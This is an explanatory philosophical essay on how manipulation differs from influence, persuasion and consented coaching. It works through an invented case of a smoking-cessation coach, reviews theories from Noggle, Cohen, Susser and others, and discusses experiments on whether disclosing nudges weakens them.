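# Manipulation and consented coaching: where the line falls

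## Influence, manipulation and coaching: the basic terms

In ordinary speech, manipulation means getting people to do, believe or want something without openly reasoning with them or forcing them. The word usually implies blame. A coach also influences people, and may praise, scold, remind and play on a client's pride to help the client reach a goal the client chose. The two can look much the same from outside, yet most people think there is a large moral difference between them.

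Until recently, few philosophers studied everyday manipulation for its own sake, according to Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026). It came up mainly in discussions of consent, because people commonly think that manipulation invalidates consent. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King wrote one of the earliest long treatments in a 1986 book on informed consent in medicine. Some writers on politics and advertising had already raised the subject in the early 1980s. Worries about online platforms have driven much of the recent interest.

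The problem of defining manipulation also arises in AI safety. Developers want AI systems that help people reach their goals, but talking to such a system can change those goals. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) reviews attempts to separate good changes from bad ones. He concludes that none works well enough for his purposes, and that a precise definition of manipulation may not exist.

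### Influence, persuasion and coercion

Influence is anything one party does that changes what another believes, wants, feels or does. The term is morally neutral and covers arguments, compliments, threats and raised eyebrows.

*An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025), the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, places manipulation among three neighbouring concepts. Rational persuasion means influencing someone by offering reasons they can weigh. Deception means influencing them by causing a false belief, and coercion means influencing them by force or serious threat.

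Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates two of these. Rick, a charity worker, explains to Valerie why she has a moral reason to help people in need. Cody tells her to choose between her money and her life. Both are open about wanting Valerie to hand over money, and in Todd's view neither is trying to manipulate her. Even Cody influences Valerie through her ability to reason, in the limited sense that he gives her a consideration she will find irresistible.

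Much influence falls between the cases of Rick and Cody. In Noggle's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans, but giving her reasons hasn't worked and he is unwilling to use force. He could charm her, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, make her feel guilty about it, nag her, sulk, warn her that her friends will reject her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People call all of these tactics manipulation, though perhaps not everyone would agree about each one, and the details matter. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulation.

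Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a related medical case. A doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient does not take a drug. The patient could refuse, though it would be awkward. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

Manipulation covers only part of the ground between reasoned argument and coercion, and philosophers disagree about which part. A graphic picture of what smoking does to the body can put smokers off without telling them anything new, yet it is not obviously manipulative. A man who wears cologne on a date hopes his date will find him attractive, but does not expect his date to reflect on why. Todd thinks many people would hesitate to call that manipulation either.

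### Two senses of "manipulation"

The word "manipulate" is neutral when we say that an engineer manipulates the controls of a machine or a scientist manipulates a variable in an experiment. In this sense it means skilful influence of any kind, and some writers use it the same way for influence on people. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues, for example, treat "manipulation" as more or less a synonym for "influence" in their studies of how people affect each other's behaviour.

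Another argument for leaving blame out of the definition is methodological. In *On the concept of political manipulation*, Whitfield (2020) deliberately uses a non-moralised concept, arguing that we have to understand what manipulation is before we can assess its place in politics. The philosopher Allen Wood similarly argues that moral argument in general should start from facts that give good reasons for approving or condemning an act. A word like "murder", which means wrongful killing, already includes the condemnation before anyone has looked at the facts.

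Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He counts as manipulation the small non-rational ways people calm one another's insecurities and get through awkward moments, and he thinks social life depends on them. These are hard to object to, but a patient who complains that a doctor manipulated them means something else.

The complaint uses "manipulation" in its critical sense, meaning influence that falls short of force or serious threat but is open to a moral objection of its own. From here on, "manipulation" has this sense unless it is labelled neutral. The definition leaves open what the objection rests on and whether every act of manipulation is wrong once everything is taken into account. Some philosophers would dispute the words "of its own". Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right.

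In its critical sense, "manipulation" risks becoming a label for any influence the speaker dislikes, so the charge needs better support than disapproval of the result. Byrnes observes that people tend to speak of "providing counsel" when an interaction seems good to them and of "manipulation" when it seems bad. If the word conveyed only that, calling a coach manipulative would express nothing more than the speaker's dislike. The critic Sarah Skwire made a related complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had described many sales practices as manipulative. She thought they were too quick to see manipulation wherever poorer people made choices that the economists themselves would not have made.

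### What manipulation is, and what is wrong with it

Cohen and Noggle both separate two questions that run through the literature. The first is which influences are manipulation, and the second is when and why manipulation is wrong. People can agree on one and disagree on the other. For example, two observers may both say that Irving manipulated Tonya but disagree about whether he was right to do so.

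The definition of manipulation and the judgment of whether it is wrong constrain each other. If manipulation is all influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then wearing cologne on a date is always wrong. Anyone who finds that absurd has to narrow the definition or drop the claim that manipulation is always wrong. A definition can also suggest why manipulation is wrong. If manipulation is much like lying, it is probably wrong for much the same reasons.

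Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than finding the specific feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. This approach suits coaching, where several features that do not always occur together can prompt a complaint.

### Always wrong, wrong unless outweighed, presumed wrong

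Philosophers also distinguish grades of wrongness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle explains these grades with a harder version of the Irving and Tonya example. Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing its location.

If manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences, Irving must not do it, even though people will die. Few philosophers accept this view, which resembles Kant's notorious position that one may never lie.

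A milder view is that manipulation is "pro tanto" ("to that extent") wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. Here the lives saved plainly outweigh it. The manipulation still counts against what Irving does, so if he could get the same answer by a method with no comparable objection, he ought to use that method instead.

Other philosophers hold that manipulation is only presumed wrong ("prima facie"), and that the presumption can lapse. When it does, nothing counts morally against the manipulation, so Irving has no moral reason to look for an alternative. The clearest cases come from sport and the theatre. A footballer who feints to send a defender the wrong way does not need a strong reason to justify it, and would not be behaving better by winning without feints.

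Marcia Baron combines these views. On her account, there is always a presumption against manipulation, but it is sometimes defeated. When it is not, the manipulation is wrong to some extent, though weightier considerations may still justify it.

Usage varies between authors. Todd calls manipulation prima facie wrong if it is permissible only with an excuse or a justification. Walking around the block, by contrast, needs neither. This definition does not distinguish an objection that has lapsed from one that is outweighed. But one of his explanations of the cologne case is a good account of how an objection might lapse. Someone who agrees to go on a date generally understands that the other person may use such tactics, and can take precautions.

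The distinction has practical consequences for coaching. Noggle describes a woman, Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This seems justified on balance, but it also seems that another way would have been better, which suggests that the manipulation involves a wrong that something else outweighs. Suppose Tonya had asked him beforehand to manipulate her. Her request might remove the objection entirely, as the rules of football do, or it might only strengthen his justification for something that still counts against him. If it removes the objection, a coach with the client's permission is free to choose any permitted method. If it only strengthens the justification, the coach should look for the least manipulative method that works.

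### Ana and Ben

Coaching here means continuing help toward an agreed goal, which is an outcome a person has told a human or AI adviser they want help to reach. Commenters on Byrnes's post disagreed about whether consent is enough to turn manipulation into coaching. One wrote that people can consent to manipulation, which then counts as guidance, therapy or life coaching. Another replied that many clients consent to coaching or therapy and later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. This commenter saw consent as a prediction, based on what one knows of the coach, that one's future self will find the changes beneficial, and not as advance approval of everything the coach might do.

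An invented case makes it possible to vary one feature at a time.

#### Example – Ana hires Ben to help her stop smoking

Ana wants to stop smoking and hires Ben, a coach. Their arrangement could go in any of these ways:

- Version A: Ben pushes Ana hard, by methods she agreed to.
- Version B: Ben secretly gets Ana's friends to shame her about smoking.
- Version C: Ben openly nags Ana to leave her job as well. She wants to keep it and has not asked for his help with it.
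- Version D: Ben coaches Ana as agreed, but earns a commission on the products he recommends and does not tell her.
- Version E: Ben coaches Ana, and she comes out of it wanting a different life from the one she had wanted before.

Two simple tests could identify manipulation. Under the hidden steering test, influence is manipulation when the person does not know its method, aim or source and could not easily find out. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended a view of this type in 2019, defining manipulation as hidden influence. Under the goal test, influence is manipulation when it pushes toward something the person does not want. The two tests give different results when applied to Ana and Ben.

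| Version | What Ben does | Manipulation, by the test of hidden steering? | Manipulation, by the goal test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pushes hard by agreed methods | No | No |
| B | Secretly gets her friends to shame her | Yes | No |
| C | Openly nags her to leave her job | No | Yes |
| D | Takes an undisclosed commission | Yes, if a hidden payment counts | Apparently not |
| E | Leaves her wanting a different life | Unclear | Unclear |

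Versions B and C give opposite results. In B, Ana can hardly fail to notice that her friends are shaming her, but she doesn't know that Ben is behind it, so the source of the influence is hidden. The shaming still pushes her toward the goal she hired him for, so B passes the goal test. In C, Ben nags her openly, and she knows exactly what he is doing and what he wants, but she objects to the goal he is pushing her toward.

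Requiring both faults does not help. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that manipulation is deceptive interference contrary to a person's presumed will. If "will" refers to Ana's goals, neither B nor C is manipulation. B might qualify if "will" also covers the means, since Ana would presumably not want Ben to recruit her friends against her.

Version A passes both tests, although a stranger who overheard one of Ben's sessions might well count it among Irving's tactics. Some philosophers count pressure short of coercion as manipulation, whether or not it is hidden. To judge Version A, they would need to know whether Ana's agreement changes the character of the pressure.

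Version D is hard to judge by the test of hidden steering because Ben hides so little. Ana knows his methods and is getting the help she asked for. Ben passes if the test covers only hidden methods but fails if it also covers hidden aims, and it is then unclear whether the fault lies in the coaching as a whole or only in the product recommendations. He might have recommended the same nicotine patches without a commission, in which case the payment did not affect his advice, though Ana would probably still want to know about it. The goal test is hard to apply to D for a different reason, which is that the result depends on how we describe what Ben is doing. He is pushing Ana toward giving up smoking, which she wants, and also toward purchases that pay him, which she may not want.

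In an older example that Todd adapts from Joel Rudinow, a man at a fork in the road sends drivers who ask for Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that arrives there. Although he lies and hides the payment, Rudinow and Todd do not think "manipulation" is the right word for what he does. Rudinow's reason is that the man exploits a goal the drivers already have and does not try to change it. If Rudinow is right, whatever Ben does wrong in D may be something other than manipulation.

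In version E the goal test gives no single answer, because Ana's goal changed. Ben led her away from what she wanted at the start, but he helped her by the standard of what she wants now. That she is pleased is weak evidence because, as Byrnes points out, a brainwashed person is also pleased afterwards. Byrnes would prefer a judgement made in advance, but before the coaching Ana may have been a poor judge of a life she had not yet considered. The test of hidden steering does not settle the case either. If Ben used only the agreed methods and had no plan to change her life, he concealed nothing, and Ana could not have found out where the coaching would lead because nobody knew. If he saw the change coming and kept quiet, he had something to conceal, and it then matters whether he was steering her toward the change or only watching it happen.

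## Judging the method: hidden steering, pressure and induced mistakes

The test of hidden steering concerns only how one person influences another. If Ben secretly steers Ana, he fails the test whether he wants her to quit smoking or take up golf. Other accounts of manipulation also focus on method, but philosophers disagree about which methods are manipulative and why.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

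Manipulation would be very rare if it literally had to bypass reason, as people often say it does. Noggle's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that changes what people do without their thinking about it, and he adds that such advertising probably doesn't work as people imagine. None of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning so completely, since she hears his complaints and thinks about what to do.

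A weaker claim, suggested by the political theorist Alan Ware in 1981, is that the target of manipulation does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Alan Strudler's narrower version, from 2005, covers changing a person's behaviour by a series of steps that would fail if the person knew about them. Strudler thought this was enough to make an influence manipulative, but did not claim that all manipulation works this way.

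The best-known version comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019), whose examples include advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and the psychological profiling of voters. On their account, influence is manipulative only if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it. The second condition matters because people overlook many things that nobody has concealed. A diner may not notice that the waiter has recommended the most expensive wine, but she could easily find out by looking at the menu.

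Different parts of an influence can be hidden:

- The fact of influence. A cafeteria manager puts the salads at eye level, and customers don't realise that anyone is trying to affect what they eat.
- The method. A surgeon tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, and does not say that 10% die. The patient knows that the surgeon is advising him, but may not know that patients seem more willing to choose an operation when they hear the survival figure.
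- The aim. Iago poses as Othello's friend while working to ruin him.
- The source. Ben's part in the shaming in version B is an example.

Radim Belohrad argued in 2019 that manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones. Tonya may know that Irving is trying to influence her, but if she mistakes his purpose, she may not consider whether to resist. This account fits flatterers and false friends, who are usually open about their attention.

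### The argument from autonomy

The main moral argument for the hidden-influence view concerns autonomy, which here means a person's ability to run her life by motives she has examined and accepts. She cannot examine an influence she does not notice, so if it changes her decision, somebody else has made part of that decision for her. Susser and colleagues therefore describe manipulation as the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulators target weaknesses in how people make decisions. Victims may lose money, but the paper treats the threat to autonomy as the deeper harm.

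The argument explains why people can still object when the result is good. People who call well-meant nudges manipulative usually know that the nudges are supposed to benefit them, but still object. Similarly, Ben cannot defend version B merely by pointing out that Ana has stopped smoking, because she objects to his going behind her back.

Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a victim of manipulation can still be fully autonomous, and that only experiments can establish whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Noggle describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class. The class improves her ability to reflect on herself and opens up new careers, so she ends up with more control over her life.

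A defender of the argument can reply that the teacher still took one decision away from the student, even if the student gained overall. This is plausible, but losing one decision is a much smaller loss than the talk of subversion suggests. When the hidden push is slight and the decision unimportant, the student may lose hardly anything.

### Open influence and harmless secrecy

Many tactics that people call manipulative are used openly. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parent almost always notices the nagging and knows what the teenager wants. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan, 2023) describes a couple, Megan and Darcy. Megan feels neglected, so she flirts with a shop assistant in front of Darcy and winks at him. Darcy knows she is only doing it to make him jealous, and he feels jealous anyway. In another of Dunstan's cases, Sarah is trying to drink less. Her friend Percy keeps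 buying her drinks and calls her ungrateful when she declines them, until she is drunk.

These cases also count against Belohrad's view, since Megan and Percy make their aims obvious. Whitfield suggests that a manipulator need only be able to deny the aim, but this does not help much, because nagging works well even when the aim is undeniable.

According to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024), Susser and colleagues would defend the hidden-influence view by classifying open influence as either coercion or persuasion, even if the persuasion relies on bad reasons. Percy's case perhaps counts as persuasion, since he offers Sarah a reason of sorts, namely that refusing a free drink is ungrateful. Megan's case is harder to classify because she offers Darcy no reason to pay her more attention, and although he might fear losing her, a wink is not a serious threat.

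Marcia Baron takes a middle position, on which very slight dishonesty can make a display of emotion manipulative. Percy, for example, may be acting more offended than he is. The hidden-influence view can then explain why some tactics that seem open are manipulative, but other people sulk because they are genuinely upset, and their sulking can be just as effective.

The view also has trouble in the other direction, with hidden influence that seems harmless.

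#### Example – The night nurse

A patient who has to decide whether to have an operation is too agitated to think. A nurse dims the light, lowers her voice and moves a noisy trolley away from his bed. He calms down, reads the form and agrees. He did not notice what she had done, and in his state he could not easily have noticed.

The nurse influenced the patient without his knowledge, but few people would say that she manipulated him. This may be because she did not mean to affect his decision. Jongepier and Klenk observe in *Online manipulation* (2022) that philosophers almost always treat manipulation as intentional. Kate Manne, however, has argued that people can manipulate others unwittingly. Baron points out that it would be strange to apologise for having unknowingly manipulated someone.

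However, the nurse may well have intended to help the patient decide, so her intentions do not settle the case. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* counts influence as manipulation only if it exploits a weakness in the person's decision-making. This explains the case better, because the nurse exploited no weakness and instead removed an obstacle to the patient's thinking. On this explanation, she differs from a manipulator in how her influence affects the patient's reasoning, not in secrecy, since both act unnoticed.

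### Does steering have to be hidden to work?

If manipulation is hidden influence, telling people about an influence should stop it from being manipulation, but it might also stop it from working. Researchers have tested whether it does with nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options or offering money. A common nudge is the default, the option that takes effect unless the person picks another.

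The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges "typically work best in the dark". In its 2011 report on behaviour change, the House of Lords considered direct disclosure ethically preferable but was willing to accept nudges that a perceptive person could detect, especially since fuller disclosure might make them less effective.

#### The advance directive experiment

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether defaults still influence choices when people are told about them. Volunteers completed a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments a person would want if they were near death and too ill to say. For each of five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, they could accept, decline in favour of comfort, or leave the decision to someone else.

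The researchers randomly gave each participant a form with either the life-prolonging answers or the comfort answers already selected. They told some participants about the defaults before they filled it in and others afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing selected.

The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*. They were about 50 years old on average and better educated than the US population. Loewenstein and colleagues report 758 participants in one sentence and 1,027 in another. Hagmann's (2014) slides on the same study, *Warning*, list 543 alumni and 216 newspaper readers, a total of 759, which is close to the lower figure.

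The table shows the percentage who chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments. The differences are in percentage points.

| Form | When participants learned of the defaults | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Afterwards | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First | Beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Second, no default | After the first form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |
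| Second, no default | Before the first form | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 |

Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that advance disclosure may have weakened the effect of the defaults but did not eliminate it. Most of the change came from people with the life-prolonging default, who chose comfort more often when they knew about the defaults beforehand. In the groups with advance disclosure, the default had a statistically significant effect on the average of the five treatments, but dialysis was the only individual treatment with a statistically significant effect.

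The defaults made no difference to how participants answered a more general question about the goal of care. More than 75% in every group preferred relief from suffering to a longer life. The researchers suggest that these educated participants may already have had firm views on that question.

The notice explained what a default is and said that some participants would find one set of answers selected and some the other. It did not mention that people tend to keep whatever answer they find selected, so participants may not have known how the default could affect them.

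#### Later experiments

In a laboratory study published in 2018, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues let participants give up part of a €10 fee, in real money, to reduce carbon emissions. The default was to give up €8. Some participants read a notice about the default's possible influence, its purpose, or both. The default raised contributions, and none of the notices significantly changed its effect. An earlier version of the paper, however, described the findings on the notice about possible influence as somewhat inconclusive. The 2018 study's main comparisons involved 333, 210 and 212 people in Germany and the Netherlands, according to *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025). Samples of that size could easily miss a modest difference.

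*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* is a meta-analysis that combines 117 measured effects from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in total. It does not include the advance directive experiment. Across the 55 effects on behaviour, disclosed nudges worked slightly better than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). The researchers call this difference medium-sized, but it is small by the usual conventions.

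Even this small advantage is doubtful. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and the researchers tried several ways of correcting for this. Two corrections gave estimates of −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero, while a third gave 0.40. The researchers also looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge. Compared with that group, hidden and disclosed nudges did not differ significantly in their effects. The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that disclosure makes nudges more effective, but it does not support Bovens's prediction either.

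Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments one by one and reached a similar conclusion. Among studies of defaults with real stakes, he found only one in which disclosure weakened the nudge. In that study, the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%.

Michaelsen also criticizes most of these experiments for comparing people who received a notice with people who did not, without checking whether the notice changed what they knew. In the several studies that did check, often only about half of the participants, or fewer, could correctly answer simple questions about the notice. And in one study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out to them. Disclosure may therefore have little effect on behavior because it hardly changes what people know.

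Participants may also have been trying to please the researchers. In the most common task, the default was to answer extra survey questions without pay, so a notice about the default could look like a request for a favour. Most studies in the meta-analysis took place online, with little at stake, and only two were field experiments, both on food choices. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects.

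#### What disclosure changes

Defaults, then, do not seem to depend on secrecy, at least when the stakes are low. On Strudler's version of the hidden-influence view, manipulation must work only because the person is unaware of it. A default that works equally well after disclosure does not meet this condition, even if someone sets it in secret. It could still be manipulation on Susser and colleagues' broader definition, because the person may not have been able to detect it.

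The results also raise a problem for the argument from autonomy, in which awareness is how people examine and control what influences them. In the advance directive experiment, the default still affected people who had been told about it beforehand. Some of them may not have understood the notice. Others may have understood it and gone along with the default anyway, just as Darcy feels jealous while knowing what Megan is doing. Telling people about an influence lets them object to it, but does not guarantee that they can resist it.

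Ben could set Ana's calendar to show a reminder about nicotine patches each morning unless she turns it off. He has no good reason to hide this, since telling her probably wouldn't make the reminder less effective. None of these studies tested anything like version B. If Ana knew that Ben had arranged her friends' disapproval, she might ignore it, and then his plan would work only if he kept it secret.

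There is some evidence that discovering hidden steering lowers people's opinion of whoever did it. In two experiments that Michaelsen reviews, this happened when participants learned about a default only afterwards. It did not generally happen in experiments where people were told in advance.

### Manipulation as pressure

Some philosophers think of manipulation as a kind of pressure that makes refusal unpleasant or disadvantageous, but not enough to amount to coercion. Sulking, nagging and emotional blackmail are obvious examples on this view, though they are awkward cases for the hidden-influence view. Joel Feinberg placed manipulation on a spectrum of force that runs from compulsion to simple requests. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a physician who will be upset if a patient declines a drug, and this pressure belongs somewhere in the middle of the spectrum.

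Michael Kligman and Charles Culver gave a more exact version in 1992. In their view, an attempt to influence someone becomes manipulative when the influencer is no longer trying in good faith to convince the person, but is trying to engineer agreement by deliberately putting pressure on motives that seem susceptible to it. In coercion, by contrast, the incentives are so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist.

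Not all manipulation involves pressure. Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by deceiving him, without pressuring him. Most writers in this group accept this and claim only that pressure short of coercion is one way to manipulate someone.

Even this limited claim may be too broad. Noggle describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments for a course of action to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. He raises the case as a problem for Baron's theory, which treats manipulativeness as a vice of excessive influence, and it is also a problem for this claim. The persistent arguer pressures the other person and behaves badly, but "manipulation" seems the wrong word.

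In 1978, Joel Rudinow suggested counting pressure as manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. Ben's firm voice would not qualify, but it would if he chose it because he knew that Ana had been afraid of her father and gave in to anyone who sounded like him. Under Rudinow's final definition, a manipulator either deceives people or plays on a supposed weakness.

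A definition with two branches covers more cases than either branch alone, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for such different things. Patricia Greenspan answers that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion. Many manipulators do combine the two, for example by exaggerating how much someone's friends will disapprove of her. Others use only one, and Noggle thinks these cases count against Greenspan's view.

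### Manipulation as an induced mistake

Noggle looks for an effect on the person that trickery and pressure share. He began in 1996 with an account of trickery, which Werner explains using Noggle's own image of a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move the levers away from these settings.

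This account helps separate honest emotional appeals from manipulative ones. If Ben shows Ana photographs of diseased lungs and she becomes as frightened as the danger warrants, he has moved her closer to the ideal. If he tells her that one more cigarette will probably kill her, he gives her a false belief and an exaggerated fear. In both conversations, he may use the same photographs and tone of voice, and Ana may know that he is trying to frighten her.

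The 1996 account does not explain nagging. A parent who gives in and buys a phone for her child need not have acquired a false belief or misplaced emotion. In his 2025 account, Noggle therefore adds another kind of mistake, akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. The parent believes that the child should not have the phone but buys it to stop the nagging. Noggle's "Mistake Account" treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention in trickery, and a choice that the person herself thinks is wrong in manipulative pressure.

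#### Whose standards decide what is a mistake?

People disagree about how much fear or guilt a situation calls for. In his 1996 paper, Noggle judged influence by the standards that the influencer sincerely thinks right for the other person. He compared this to lying, which depends on what the speaker believes rather than on what is true.

Werner argues that the 1996 account excuses some people too easily. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student from an oppressed group in a way meant to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly. The principal sincerely believes that fear and submission are appropriate for her, so on this account he may not be manipulating her. Werner's more extreme character, Egon, thinks that other people's beliefs and feelings are ideal whenever they serve him, so the account implies that he could never manipulate anyone, however much he lied.

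The same problem could arise in coaching. Suppose Ben sincerely thinks that smokers ought to be disgusted with themselves. By his own standards, he would not be manipulating Ana if he made her feel worthless.

Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, under which Ben does manipulate Ana if the disgust is out of proportion. Someone then has to decide how much disgust is appropriate. An objective standard still seems better for Ana's case, because her complaint is about what Ben's sessions did to her, and she would not withdraw it if she learned that he believed everything he said.

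#### Cohen's objection

Cohen questions whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia. Noggle, discussing his own theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that it remains to be seen whether the claim is convincing.

Emotional blackmail is one case that supports the doubt. Suppose Irving makes it clear that he will sulk all weekend if Tonya visits her sister, and Tonya decides that, given the sulking, she would rather stay at home. She has made no mistake about the facts and is doing what she thinks best in the circumstances, which Irving has changed. Most people would still consider this a clear case of manipulation.

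A defender of the Mistake Account could say that Tonya gives too much weight to a few unpleasant days, or that she still believes she ought to go. One of these will sometimes be true. When neither is, the defender has to say that Irving has wronged her in some other way, perhaps by making a small threat. That reply is possible, but it leaves the account with the same kind of gap that Noggle introduced akrasia to fill.

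### Manipulation without a strict definition

Cohen concludes that no set of conditions fits all manipulation and nothing else. Felicia Ackerman argued for a similar view in 1995. She listed features that people associate with manipulation, such as deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, and held that none of them is always present or enough by itself to make something manipulative.

In Cohen's version, manipulation is a cluster concept, which means that an influence counts as manipulation to the extent that it resembles the clearest cases. What holds the concept together, he thinks, is a metaphor of operating someone as though they were a mechanism. The metaphor is more apt the more of the following features an influence has:

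- the influencer intends to operate the person in this way
- the influence works by getting into the person's head
- it exploits psychological weaknesses
- it is not transparent
- it has effects that the person does not want
- it departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Most of these features come in degrees, and so does manipulation. There is no exact point at which encouragement turns into manipulation, although some cases clearly fall on one side or the other. Jongepier and Klenk make the same point with a comparison adapted from Sophie Grace Chappell, that geologists can study mountains even though nobody can say exactly where a mountain begins.

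The cluster view easily accommodates the counterexamples that trouble the other accounts. Open nagging and secret framing can both be manipulation because they resemble the clearest cases in different ways. The view is less useful for settling an argument. If Ben says he was only encouraging Ana and she says he manipulated her, they can use the list of features to decide what to discuss, but it doesn't specify how many features make something manipulation.

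Jongepier and Klenk point out that if manipulative acts have no single feature in common, no single moral objection can apply to all of them. A critic would have to explain what was wrong with the particular secrecy or pressure, as Barnhill recommends.

### Ana and Ben again

The accounts give different results for the two versions in which Ben sticks to the goal Ana chose. In version A, he phones her every morning, tells her bluntly when she is making excuses and reminds her of what she said about her children, all of which she agreed to.

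| Account | Version A: hard pushing by agreed methods | Version B: shaming by secretly recruited friends |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Hidden intention | Not manipulation | Unclear |
| Pressure short of coercion | Manipulation, unless pressure must target a weakness | Manipulation |
| Induced mistake | Usually not manipulation | Usually manipulation |
| Cluster concept | Some resemblance to clear cases | Close resemblance to clear cases |

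Belohrad's account gives an unclear result in version B because Ana knows Ben's main intention, which is to get her to stop smoking, but doesn't know that he intends to use her friends to do it. The friends fit the account better, since they pretend to be speaking only for themselves.

On the pressure account, versions A and B are much alike. In both, Ben makes smoking unpleasant for Ana, and a morning phone call could be harder to bear than a remark from a friend. Rudinow's restriction might clear him in version A if he avoids her particular weaknesses. But pressure alone cannot explain why Ana would feel betrayed if she discovered what he did in version B. We need the hidden-influence view for that, or at least its point about secrecy.

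Under the Mistake Account, whether version B is manipulative depends on what Ana comes to believe. She probably thinks that several people independently became disgusted with her in the same week. This false belief may make her more ashamed than she has reason to be. If her friends had long disapproved and Ben only encouraged them to say so, her shame might be about right, and her remaining mistake would be thinking they spoke up unprompted.

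In version A, the pressure supports Ana's own judgement. She believes she should stop smoking but keeps acting against that belief. When Ben's call gets her past a craving, he prevents an akratic choice, so by Noggle's standard he does not manipulate her unless he also deceives her or works up feelings that the facts do not justify. This result depends on her still wanting to stop. If she thought it over carefully and decided to go on smoking, the same call could wear her down until she acted against her new decision.

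## Judging the goal: pushing against someone's will

Whether Ben's morning call helps Ana or wears her down depends on what she wants, so an account of his method alone is incomplete. Several philosophers include the target's will or interests in their definitions of manipulation, although none of the definitions discussed here relies on the goal alone.

### Definitions that mention the goal

Goodin's test for manipulation, from *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), requires both deception and a conflict with the person's presumed will (quoted by Noggle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Because the will is only presumed, an observer can apply the test without asking the person what they want.

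The test works well for one of Whitfield's opening cases in *On the concept of political manipulation*, in which callers falsely tell minority voters that polling places have closed. The calls are deceptive, and we can presume that people who were about to vote wanted to. The test gives a different result for a surprise party, where the hosts lie to the guest of honour for weeks but presume she will enjoy the party. If they are right, few people would say they manipulated her.

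Whitfield thinks Goodin's definition conflicts with our considered judgements. Whitfield defines manipulation as a deliberate attempt to make someone want, intend or do something other than what the manipulator believes she wants or intends. The manipulator must also use methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them.

This definition depends on what the manipulator believes about the target. Suppose an aide tricks a senator into voting for a bill that he thinks she opposes, when she had already decided to support it. On Whitfield's account, this is attempted manipulation, which seems right as a judgement of the aide. The definition is less convincing when the manipulator wrongly believes that the target shares his goal. If a coach wrongly assumes that his client wants to lose weight and tricks her into dieting, the definition implies that he is not manipulating her.

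Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition refers to the target's interests instead of her will. Like Noggle in 1996, she treats manipulation as influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. She adds that the person must fall short in a way that is typically not in her self-interest, or is unlikely to be in the present context. This clause probably excludes giving a nervous friend a slightly inflated idea of her chances before an interview, since a little overconfidence tends to help people in interviews. The word "typically" keeps some well-meant influence within the definition. Excessive guilt is usually bad for people, so someone who makes a friend feel excessively guilty may be manipulating her even if the guilt happens to do her good.

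Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, uses a weaker condition, describing manipulation as a way of getting someone to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Most successful advice does this too. Someone may also have no objection to a thing they were not inclined to do.

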